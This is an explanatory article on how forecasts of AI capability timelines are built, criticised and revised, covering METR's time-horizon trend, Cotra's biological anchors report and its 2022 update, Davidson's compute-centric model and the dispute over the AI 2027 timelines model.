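# Standards for Evaluating and Revising Forecasts of AI Capability Timelines

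## What an AI timeline forecast states and where it can go wrong

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, called the milestone. The milestone can be narrow (an AI that writes software as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company) or very broad (machines that outperform people at every task). Researchers, AI companies and forecasting websites publish these forecasts and revise them often, sometimes by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, examines forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the community's median date for AGI fell from about 2070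 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Some critics of AI timeline forecasts think the dates are too early, some think they are too late, and some deny that anyone can forecast them. These criticisms are hard to weigh without knowing what a forecast consists of, because a forecast can be wrong in one part without being wrong in the others.

### The parts of a forecast

A full forecast has seven parts: a milestone, a measured trend that leads towards it, an assumed curve that extends the trend into the future, values for the curve's parameters, code that does the calculation, the resulting probability distribution, and a presentation to the public. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published all seven in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, so critics could object to specific parts. Many forecasts have fewer parts. When a company names a year for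 "powerful AI", it gives readers little to examine beyond a milestone, often a vague one, and a presentation.

That forecast uses the trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced the measure in March 2025. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, while one of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success rate against human time for each model. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at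 which its curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) disputes the way these curves were fitted.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every seven months. At 80% success the horizons were four to six times shorter, but they doubled at nearly the same rate. (The hours are human hours. An AI with a one-hour horizon may finish the task in a few minutes.)

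### A toy forecast

A forecast might set as its milestone an AI that completes, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person one working month, or about 167 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for the best public model in March 2025. From that starting point, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 × 60 / 15 = 668, which takes about 9.4 doublings. The milestone arrives around September 2030 (after about 66 months) if every doubling takes seven months, or around May 2028 (after about 38 months) if every doubling takes four.

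Both doubling times are defensible readings of the same data, but choosing one over the other moves the forecast date by more than two years. A doubling time of seven months fits the record from 2019 to 2025. The models of 2024 and early 2025 improved faster, with a doubling time closer to four months, but Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from those years and put little confidence in the faster trend.

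Forecasters also choose the threshold and the curve. The table gives the number of months from March 2025 to each threshold. Its last two columns use two alternatives to steady growth that Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in subexponential growth, each takes 10% more.

| Threshold, at 80% success | Doublings needed | Every doubling 7 months | Every doubling 4 months | 7 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 7 months at first, then 10% longer each time |
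|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 7.3 | 51 | 29 | 38 | 71 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 66 | 38 | 44 | 101 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 13.0 | 91 | 52 | 52 | 171 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 114 | 65 | 57 | 261 |

With steady seven-month doublings, raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the milestone by four years. On the superexponential curve, the same change delays it by 13 months because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take t(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months. For d below 1, that total never exceeds t/(1 − d). With t = 7 and d = 0.9, the limit is 70 months. By then the horizon is infinite and the AI has passed every finite threshold, only four months after the steady curve reaches one working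 month.

The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between 50% and 80% success at about two doublings of the time horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, requiring 50% success instead of 80% at a one-month horizon makes the forecast date about 14 months earlier. If METR's tasks overstate the AI's time horizon by a factor of ten, the true starting point is 3.3 doublings lower, which adds 23 months.

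### From one date to a distribution

Each cell of the table is a single date. To forecast a distribution of dates, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input (the doubling time, the threshold, the shape of the curve). A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times, and the resulting dates form the distribution.

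People then summarise the spread in one number, which causes a lot of confusion. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The mode is the single most likely date, usually a year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. The median of a timeline forecast tends to be later than the mode, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late.

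The difference has misled newspapers. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and others had compared its old modal year with the output of its new model and reported the gap as a change of mind. That output was a third kind of number, the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. It can differ a good deal from the median of the full simulation. The group had moved its dates later, but by less than the headlines implied. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians and new mode very prominently.

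A forecaster's belief can also differ from the output of their model. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic reported that his all-things-considered median was 2030, because he had added time for things the models left out and for the chance that they were wrong. Showing that such a model gives a date one year too early therefore does not show that the forecaster's belief is a year off, since the forecaster may already have allowed for such errors.

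### Sorting objections by the part they attack

People criticize milestones for being too vague to check or for being the wrong thing to wait for. Forecasters can fix the vagueness by defining a milestone precisely enough that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had been reached. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for a prediction by the AI company Anthropic before giving it a probability of around 6%. Wording can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues note that in one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. They also point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

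The dispute over whether a one-month horizon is enough to replace a software engineer is harder to settle. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Evidence comes as real systems pass each threshold and companies find out whether they still need the engineers. Another option is to measure something closer to the milestone, such as coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding work. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the level that corresponds to full coding automation is much less uncertain when measured in coding uplift than in time horizons.

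The trend may not carry over to ordinary work, because test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring and most ordinary work does not. How much this matters depends on whether real work shortens the AI's horizon or slows its growth. A horizon ten times shorter would delay the date in the toy forecast by 23 months, whereas a doubling time of 14 months instead of seven would delay it by more than five years. Kwa and colleagues looked for both effects. AI models did worse on the messier tasks in their set but improved on them at a similar rate, which favours a shorter horizon over slower growth. Their results do not rule out a slower trend on the work that software engineers actually do, and measuring horizons on that work would settle the question.

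Objections to the shape of the curve matter most and take the longest to resolve. In the toy example, the first four doublings take 24 months on the superexponential curve and 28 on the steady one. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval for the doubling time of 166 to 240 days, so four doublings could take about 22 to 32 months, a range that includes both curves. Two years of new data might not distinguish two curves whose later predictions differ by years. In the meantime, both sides argue from theory. In the 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland argued that an AI better than the best human at every task would have no upper limit to its time horizon, and that growth must become superexponential at some point to get there. Someone can accept this argument and still think the bend is decades away. Lifland called the shape of the curve and the threshold the two big limitations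 of forecasting from time horizons.

An objection to a parameter value ("seven months, not four") is easier to handle. New models can be measured, and a sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time, shows whether the disagreement matters much to the forecast, but only for the assumptions someone chose to vary. Kwa and colleagues ran the toy example's calculation for a one-month horizon at 50% success and perturbed their tasks, runs, models and fitting choices. They got a central date of mid-2029 with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and from how well the tasks represent real work.

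Errors in code are the easiest to settle because anyone can run the program and compare it with the description. After the pseudonymous critic titotal did this with the AI 2027 model, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* confirmed a bug, and fixing it moved the median by about nine months.

A critic may accept a forecast's central date but argue that its distribution is too narrow. The arrival date of a single capability cannot test this, because even with well-calibrated forecasts, one event in five should fall outside its 80% interval. Testing it requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and therefore forecasts of nearer events.

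Complaints about presentation need a different kind of check, which compares what the public saw with what the authors calculated. In a fair example from *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic found the name odd because the published medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The critic was right about the medians, and the reply was also right that 2027 was roughly the modal year. A complaint like this can show that readers got the wrong idea, but it does not change the forecast itself.

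Each of these objections concerns a specific part of the forecast, and most come with a direction and a rough size. More general remarks, such as that nobody can predict technology or that people have been promising thinking machines for decades, change no number in the table and apply equally well to a forecast of 2028 and a forecast of 2090. They might still be correct. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. That is a reason to trust every date less, but it doesn't show whether 2030 is too early or too late. If a critic says how much wider the distribution should be, the remark becomes a specific objection that can be tested against evidence.

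### Checking the three main methods

Most forecasts come from surveys, from trend extrapolation or from structural models, and the methods differ in how soon anyone can catch a mistake.

Outsiders can't inspect the reasoning behind survey answers as they could a curve or code. They can check whether the same people were right about nearer milestones that have since come due, and whether their answers stay consistent when the wording changes. The 69-year gap is a bad result for consistency. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the field but are not trained forecasters, that skilled forecasters usually lack the technical knowledge, and that no evidence yet shows which kind of expertise matters more for forecasting AGI.

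Trend extrapolation gets the quickest feedback. A seven-month doubling time implies a particular horizon for the best model six months from now, which can be checked against a measurement. This check tests the trend and the curve but not the threshold, so a forecaster can predict every new model's horizon correctly and still misjudge what the final number means. The check also works only while the test can still measure new models. By the time of the AXRP interview, the latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours, and AI models were close to exhausting METR's set of tasks.

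Structural models calculate a date from the supposed causes of progress: computing power, the efficiency of algorithms, and the help that AI gives to AI research. Each input can be tested separately, since computing power and spending leave records. The whole model can be tested with a backcast, which means running it backwards to see whether it reproduces the past, or by having outsiders rebuild it from scratch. Little of that rebuilding has happened. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication of two of the most influential structural models, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020 and Tom Davidson's from 2023. A good backcast is weaker evidence when the modeller chose the parameters partly to fit past data. Lifland told AXRP that he set the bend in his newer model's curve partly by intuition about how hard successive doublings would be and partly by how well the result fitted the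 existing data.

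## Biological anchors, its critics and its revision, 2020 to 2023

People have long complained that AI forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by hand, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They called this weak evidence that experts favour that range. They found less support for a rival theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

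Sarma and colleagues cite this analysis as showing that experts' dates look no different from anyone else's. That result came from a mistake, which AI Impacts traced in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction appealed to expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala had taken it to record whether the predictor was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by type of predictor and found that 54% of those from people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Some clustering therefore remains, and different kinds of predictor do seem to give different dates, though Armstrong called the data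 "incredibly sparse".

People may well say AI is twenty years away when they have no way to calculate a date. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters would do better if they broke the problem into parts and built models, since they get almost no feedback on their guesses. They also warned about a popular kind of model, in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. They argued that such a model is valid only if its author can show that AI needs no new insights. Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra followed their advice, but built the kind of model they had warned about.

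### How the biological anchors forecast works

Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020. Most people call it "biological anchors" or "bio anchors". Its milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. AXRP's interview with Cotra, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), covers this milestone in detail. She asked when someone would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, which meant estimating how much computing power the training would need and how much a developer could buy each year.

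The unit for both is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would take, so Cotra turned to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors. The most extravagant one counts all the computation that animal nervous systems have done over the whole of evolution. The ones that matter most start from the human brain. They assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain does, and then work out what it would cost to train:

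training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a neural network and the amount of data it needs. In Cotra's model, this number grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). She called the seconds per data point the effective horizon length, meaning how long the AI has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback about once a second. An AI practising how to master a new skill might have to act for hours before getting any. Increasing the horizon from one second to a thousand multiplies the computation needed for training by a thousand.

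Cotra divided 90% of her weight among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

On the supply side, she extended three trends. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed this would double about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run was rising quickly from a low base. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Multiplying computing power by these efficiency gains gives effective compute. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the probability that the effective compute affordable in that year exceeds the requirement.

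Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog review, reports that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's all-things-considered forecast was similar, with a median of about 2050.

### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. It begins in 1988 with Moravec, who had projected strong AI for around 2010 from a similar comparison with the brain. Yudkowsky argued that people can predict that AI will arrive eventually but can almost never predict when until it is about two years away. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make calculations about the old one irrelevant. He thought Cotra's caveats made things worse, because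 a long and careful report gives readers more confidence in a number he believed she should have discarded. He also thought her dates were too late.

Yudkowsky's claim that the trick never works was premature. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the history of these forecasts. In 1999, Moravec moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who also started from the brain's operations per second, said in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Nobody can score those two predictions yet, but they look a good deal better today than they did in 2021, and better than Cotra's. But the method has produced forecasts of 2010, the late 2020s, 2040 and 2052, so its results depend heavily on the inputs people choose, which was a large part of Yudkowsky's point.

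In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make, both about how people would build transformative AI and about how closely her compute estimates should determine anyone's overall forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people mention, but said it was still useful.

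The bounding argument is roughly that if a wasteful way of building AI would become affordable by some year, a cleverer way should work sooner, so that year is a soft upper limit on when AI will be built. Karnofsky granted that someone who expects AI earlier for unrelated reasons has no need to change their mind.

Karnofsky's defence, which treats the anchors as an upper limit, is a reasonable way to use the report, but it undercuts the report's most quoted number, because an upper limit doesn't have a median. If the anchors only limit how late AI could arrive, they don't support the claim that there was just a 10% chance of it by 2031. The defence leaves the report's inputs and outputs unchanged, but it means people should rely less on the early half of the distribution, which they were using to decide how urgently to act.

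Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't change an input either, and taken literally, it leaves the reader with no distribution. His point about new approaches could have changed an input, because Cotra considered both steady algorithmic progress and the chance of a breakthrough that suddenly made training feasible. Her forecast gave a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036. If a critic had argued for an independent 30% chance that researchers would find a better approach by then, the probability would have risen to 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or about 40%, and people could then have debated the 30%.

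Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits Yudkowsky with being right about the direction. He had reasoned that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. So far, progress has come from deep learning, and the new approach he expected hasn't appeared.

### Objections to single inputs

Other critics objected to particular parts of the calculation. In his 2020 review, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to what he called Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, which averaged over anchors that rest on different theories of what makes AI hard. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure mostly concealed one assumption, that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the price of computing) would continue. He added, almost as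 an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

The aside turned out to matter most. In the paper, Hernandez and Brown compared six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the training computation needed to match the 2012 one had fallen by a factor of 44. It had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative AI that nobody had built. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

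Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about 3 a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. So Cotra's downward adjustment was a mistake, but even the unadjusted 1.7 would have been much too low. Most of the error came from using image classification, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

A simplified version of the model assumes that transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as the best training run of 2020, about the gap that Astral Codex Ten describes, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate. In Cotra's version, spending growth eventually slows, which is one reason her median is later than the first row here. According to the retrospective, her growth rate was 3.6 times a year and the measured rate was 10.7.

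| Inputs | Years from 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rate, 3.6 times a year | 21.6 | |
| Same, but training needs 1,000 times more compute | 27.0 | 5.4 later |
| Same, but a dollar bought 10 times more computing in 2020 | 19.8 | 1.8 earlier |
| Same, but algorithmic efficiency grows 1.7 times a year instead of 1.3 | 18.0 | 3.6 earlier |
| Same, but algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times a year | 13.1 | 8.5 earlier |
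| Measured growth rate, 10.7 times a year | 11.7 | 9.9 earlier |

Much of the debate was about the anchors, but a thousandfold error in an anchor shifts the forecast by only five years, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that, in the full model, dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the extreme anchors cancel out. This also limits how far Roodman's objection could have moved the median, although the objection might have changed the width of the distribution a lot.

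Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, raised another good objection, that Cotra's distribution was too narrow because she had entered quantities such as the halving time of computing prices as fixed numbers. He also had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted faster algorithmic progress. If she had entered a range for algorithmic progress, the simulation would have produced more early dates, and a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified the input that most needed work. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them. Her published distribution still gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the median that Astral Codex Ten considers typical in 2026.

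That last comparison is between one forecast and later forecasts, since no AI has yet made the economy grow ten times faster. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, the people who now call her median twenty years too late will have been wrong. The error in the growth rate is better established, because it concerns things that have already happened.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

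| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Period in which the probability rises from 10% to 60% | about 2032 to 2064 | about 2026 to 2050 |

She also calculated how strong her reasons had to be to justify the change. Her odds rose from 15 to 85 to 35 to 65, a factor of about three, so everything she had seen and thought since 2020 had to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't.

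Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date mostly because she had reconsidered her own model. She listed seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance, and the top four were of this kind.

The most important change was that Cotra lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. If the field is ten years from building an AI scientist, and automating AI research makes progress ten times faster, the remaining time falls to one year. Her 2020 and 2022 medians are hard to compare because they are for different milestones. The argument also brings the old milestone closer, provided that AI research can speed up that much without running short of computing power, which one commenter doubted.

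She had also changed her mind about horizon length. She had assumed that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would take long, expensive episodes. She had seen little evidence that this kind of training was getting cheaper, but she now doubted that it was necessary, since AI that writes code could speed up AI research without it. For the same reason, she gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one second, whereas her old "short horizon" anchor had averaged 32 seconds. She also thought she should have let chips and algorithms improve faster as investment rose, instead of simply extending their trends as the original had.

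One item on the list was a plain error. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, or nearly tenfold altogether. That equals eight years of progress in chips at her assumed rate of improvement, but correcting it moves the date by less than two years in the simplified model above, because spending is also growing and algorithms are improving.

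Only two of the seven were new evidence about the world. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given that an 80% chance, so it could not change her forecast much. AI had also done better than forecasters expected on several benchmarks from a 2021 forecasting contest, though she wasn't sure how much weight this deserved. A commenter pointed out that the biggest surprises came from fairly simple techniques run with enormous amounts of computing, which makes them better evidence about spending than about research. In the other direction, she was a little surprised that companies hadn't turned language models into more useful products by then, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

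The Chinchilla result of 2022 showed that, for the most efficient use of computing, training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that data grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. In her model the change delays transformative AI, because the size of the network is fixed by comparison with the brain and a network of that size now needs more data. A commenter found it absurd that the discovery of a more efficient way to train AI could make the date later. Both inferences are valid, because Cotra's holds the size of the network fixed while the commenter's holds its performance fixed. In a case like this the objection is to the anchor, so more data about training efficiency won't settle it.

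Readers also checked the new numbers against each other, which took no knowledge of AI and turned up real problems. One reader pointed out that going from 50% in 2040 to 60% in 2050 implies about 1% a year, after nearly 4% a year in the late 2030s. Cotra replied that a boom in spending could not last, so the chance per year should be high during the boom and lower after it. The reader agreed about the slowdown but said she would have to be very sure it came around 2040 to get such a sharp drop. Another reader noticed that 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030 left only 5% for the four years in between. Cotra conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit high.

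Cotra's revision left the least accurate input, the rate of algorithmic progress, mostly unchanged. She now expected rising investment to speed up that progress, but her list of corrections didn't include the base rate. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. Epoch AI later estimated an even shorter doubling time. The median forecast therefore moved in what now looks like the right direction, but for reasons that had little to do with the largest error.

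Cotra was unusually frank about the pressures on her. A big change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. In the other direction, most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

### Two corrections from 2023 forecasts

In its 2025 reply to titotal, AI Futures Project gave two examples to show that large errors are normal in this field. Both involve forecasts from 2023, and both corrections point towards earlier dates.

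In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) broke the arrival of AGI into a series of necessary steps in software, hardware and society. They estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The estimates ranged from 16% to 95%, and their product was 0.4%. They set a demanding milestone, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so an expensive superhuman AI would not count. Part of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's therefore comes from different definitions.

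Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objected to their estimate of inference cost, the cost of running a trained AI. He found that their median estimate of the computing required was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, cheaper chips alone would take 66 years to make up 8 orders of magnitude, so anyone who accepts the estimate will consider arrival by 2043 almost impossible.

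Yet the objection alone can't change the headline estimate much. Even if a critic raised the least likely step from 16% to certainty and left the others unchanged, the product would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. To get a forecast like Cotra's, a critic has to dispute several steps or argue that they are connected, so that the remaining obstacles would be much easier to overcome in a world with cheap and capable AI.

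The other correction concerns a model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up the research that improves it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) put the median training requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP. According to Coefficient Giving, which funded the work, Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them. In his simulation, AI took a median of three years to cross that gap.

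AI Futures Project wrote that fixing an error in some key parameters moved the model's median from about 2040 to about 2030. John Crox made the correction in early 2025, and his own account describes two changes. One corrected an error in the ordinary sense, replacing the original growth rate of effective compute, about 2.5 times a year, with Epoch AI's figure of about 12. (Astral Codex Ten gives these rates as 3.6 and 10.7, and puts Davidson's original median at 2043.) This change alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034.

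Crox also estimated that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a judgement he admitted was hard to ground in data. Because AI had come that far on so little computing, he cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and his two changes together gave late 2028. He then allowed for slower growth in spending and built three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The figure of 2030 is the approximate mean of these dates, not the median of a simulated distribution. Someone who accepts the measured growth rates but not the 2.5% estimate would move Davidson's date only to 2034.

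## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics, April to December 2025

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computing power an advanced AI would need, and they had no measurement to check their guesses against. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, gave forecasters a trend they could measure in existing AI models. A month later, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated that trend to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, and published the calculation and its code alongside the AI 2027 scenario.

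Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. In June, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, went through the code line by line and objected to nearly every part of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Lifland answered the same day, and the AI Futures Project published a much longer answer in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Some of the objections turned out to shift the forecast by months or years, and others barely changed it.

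### The two methods

A company reaches the superhuman coder milestone if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (at 80% success) and counts the doublings needed to reach a threshold, which Lifland put at ten working years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The first doubling takes 4.5 months at the median, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes equally long, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model then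 adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI internally than they have released.

The earlier steps give a number of months at the 2024 pace of progress. The last step shortens it, because AI that writes code should speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's median case, algorithmic progress is 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives.

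Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, on which people work for up to eight hours. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6, and the forecasters estimated when an AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They then estimated how long it would take to get from there to real work at an AI company, with a separate estimate for each difficulty. The table gives their median estimates in months at the 2024 pace. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied a separate set.

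| Gap to cross after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
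| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had the best data for the top row and for cost and speed, and estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. FutureSearch gave the lowest estimate in the top row, but its median forecast was later (2032, against 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic) because its forecasters expected the remaining gaps to take much longer. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they accepted the list of steps and, roughly, the RE-Bench date.

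A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* disputed the list of gaps, arguing that people keep discovering new ones once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, but that the pattern deserved attention. The model allows three to fifteen months for undiscovered gaps, in a row called "Everything else", so the critic was in effect objecting that this is too little. titotal mostly didn't assess the gaps, considering them outside their expertise, but noted that nobody has a good way to check guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

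### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described their superexponential curve in words and gave no equation for it, so titotal derived one. It starts from the toy forecast's sum for n doublings, with T₀ for the length of the first doubling and α for the fraction by which each later one is shorter than the last:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

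n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Substituting n gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6). The term in brackets reaches zero at 45 months, around the end of 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers, which can't represent a time horizon.

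The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after a period of T₀/α, which depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's, which is 80 times higher, after 37. If AI in 2025 had a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings, but the curve would still have reached Lifland's threshold after 45 months. A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which also includes the slower curves, with the 15-nanosecond starting horizon. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

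AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. On a superexponential curve, the length of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, they must take longer at shorter horizons, so a lower start shifts the whole curve to the right. In the 15-nanosecond case, the first doubling would take about 16 years and the date when the horizon becomes infinite would move back by about 159 years, which removes the absurd result.

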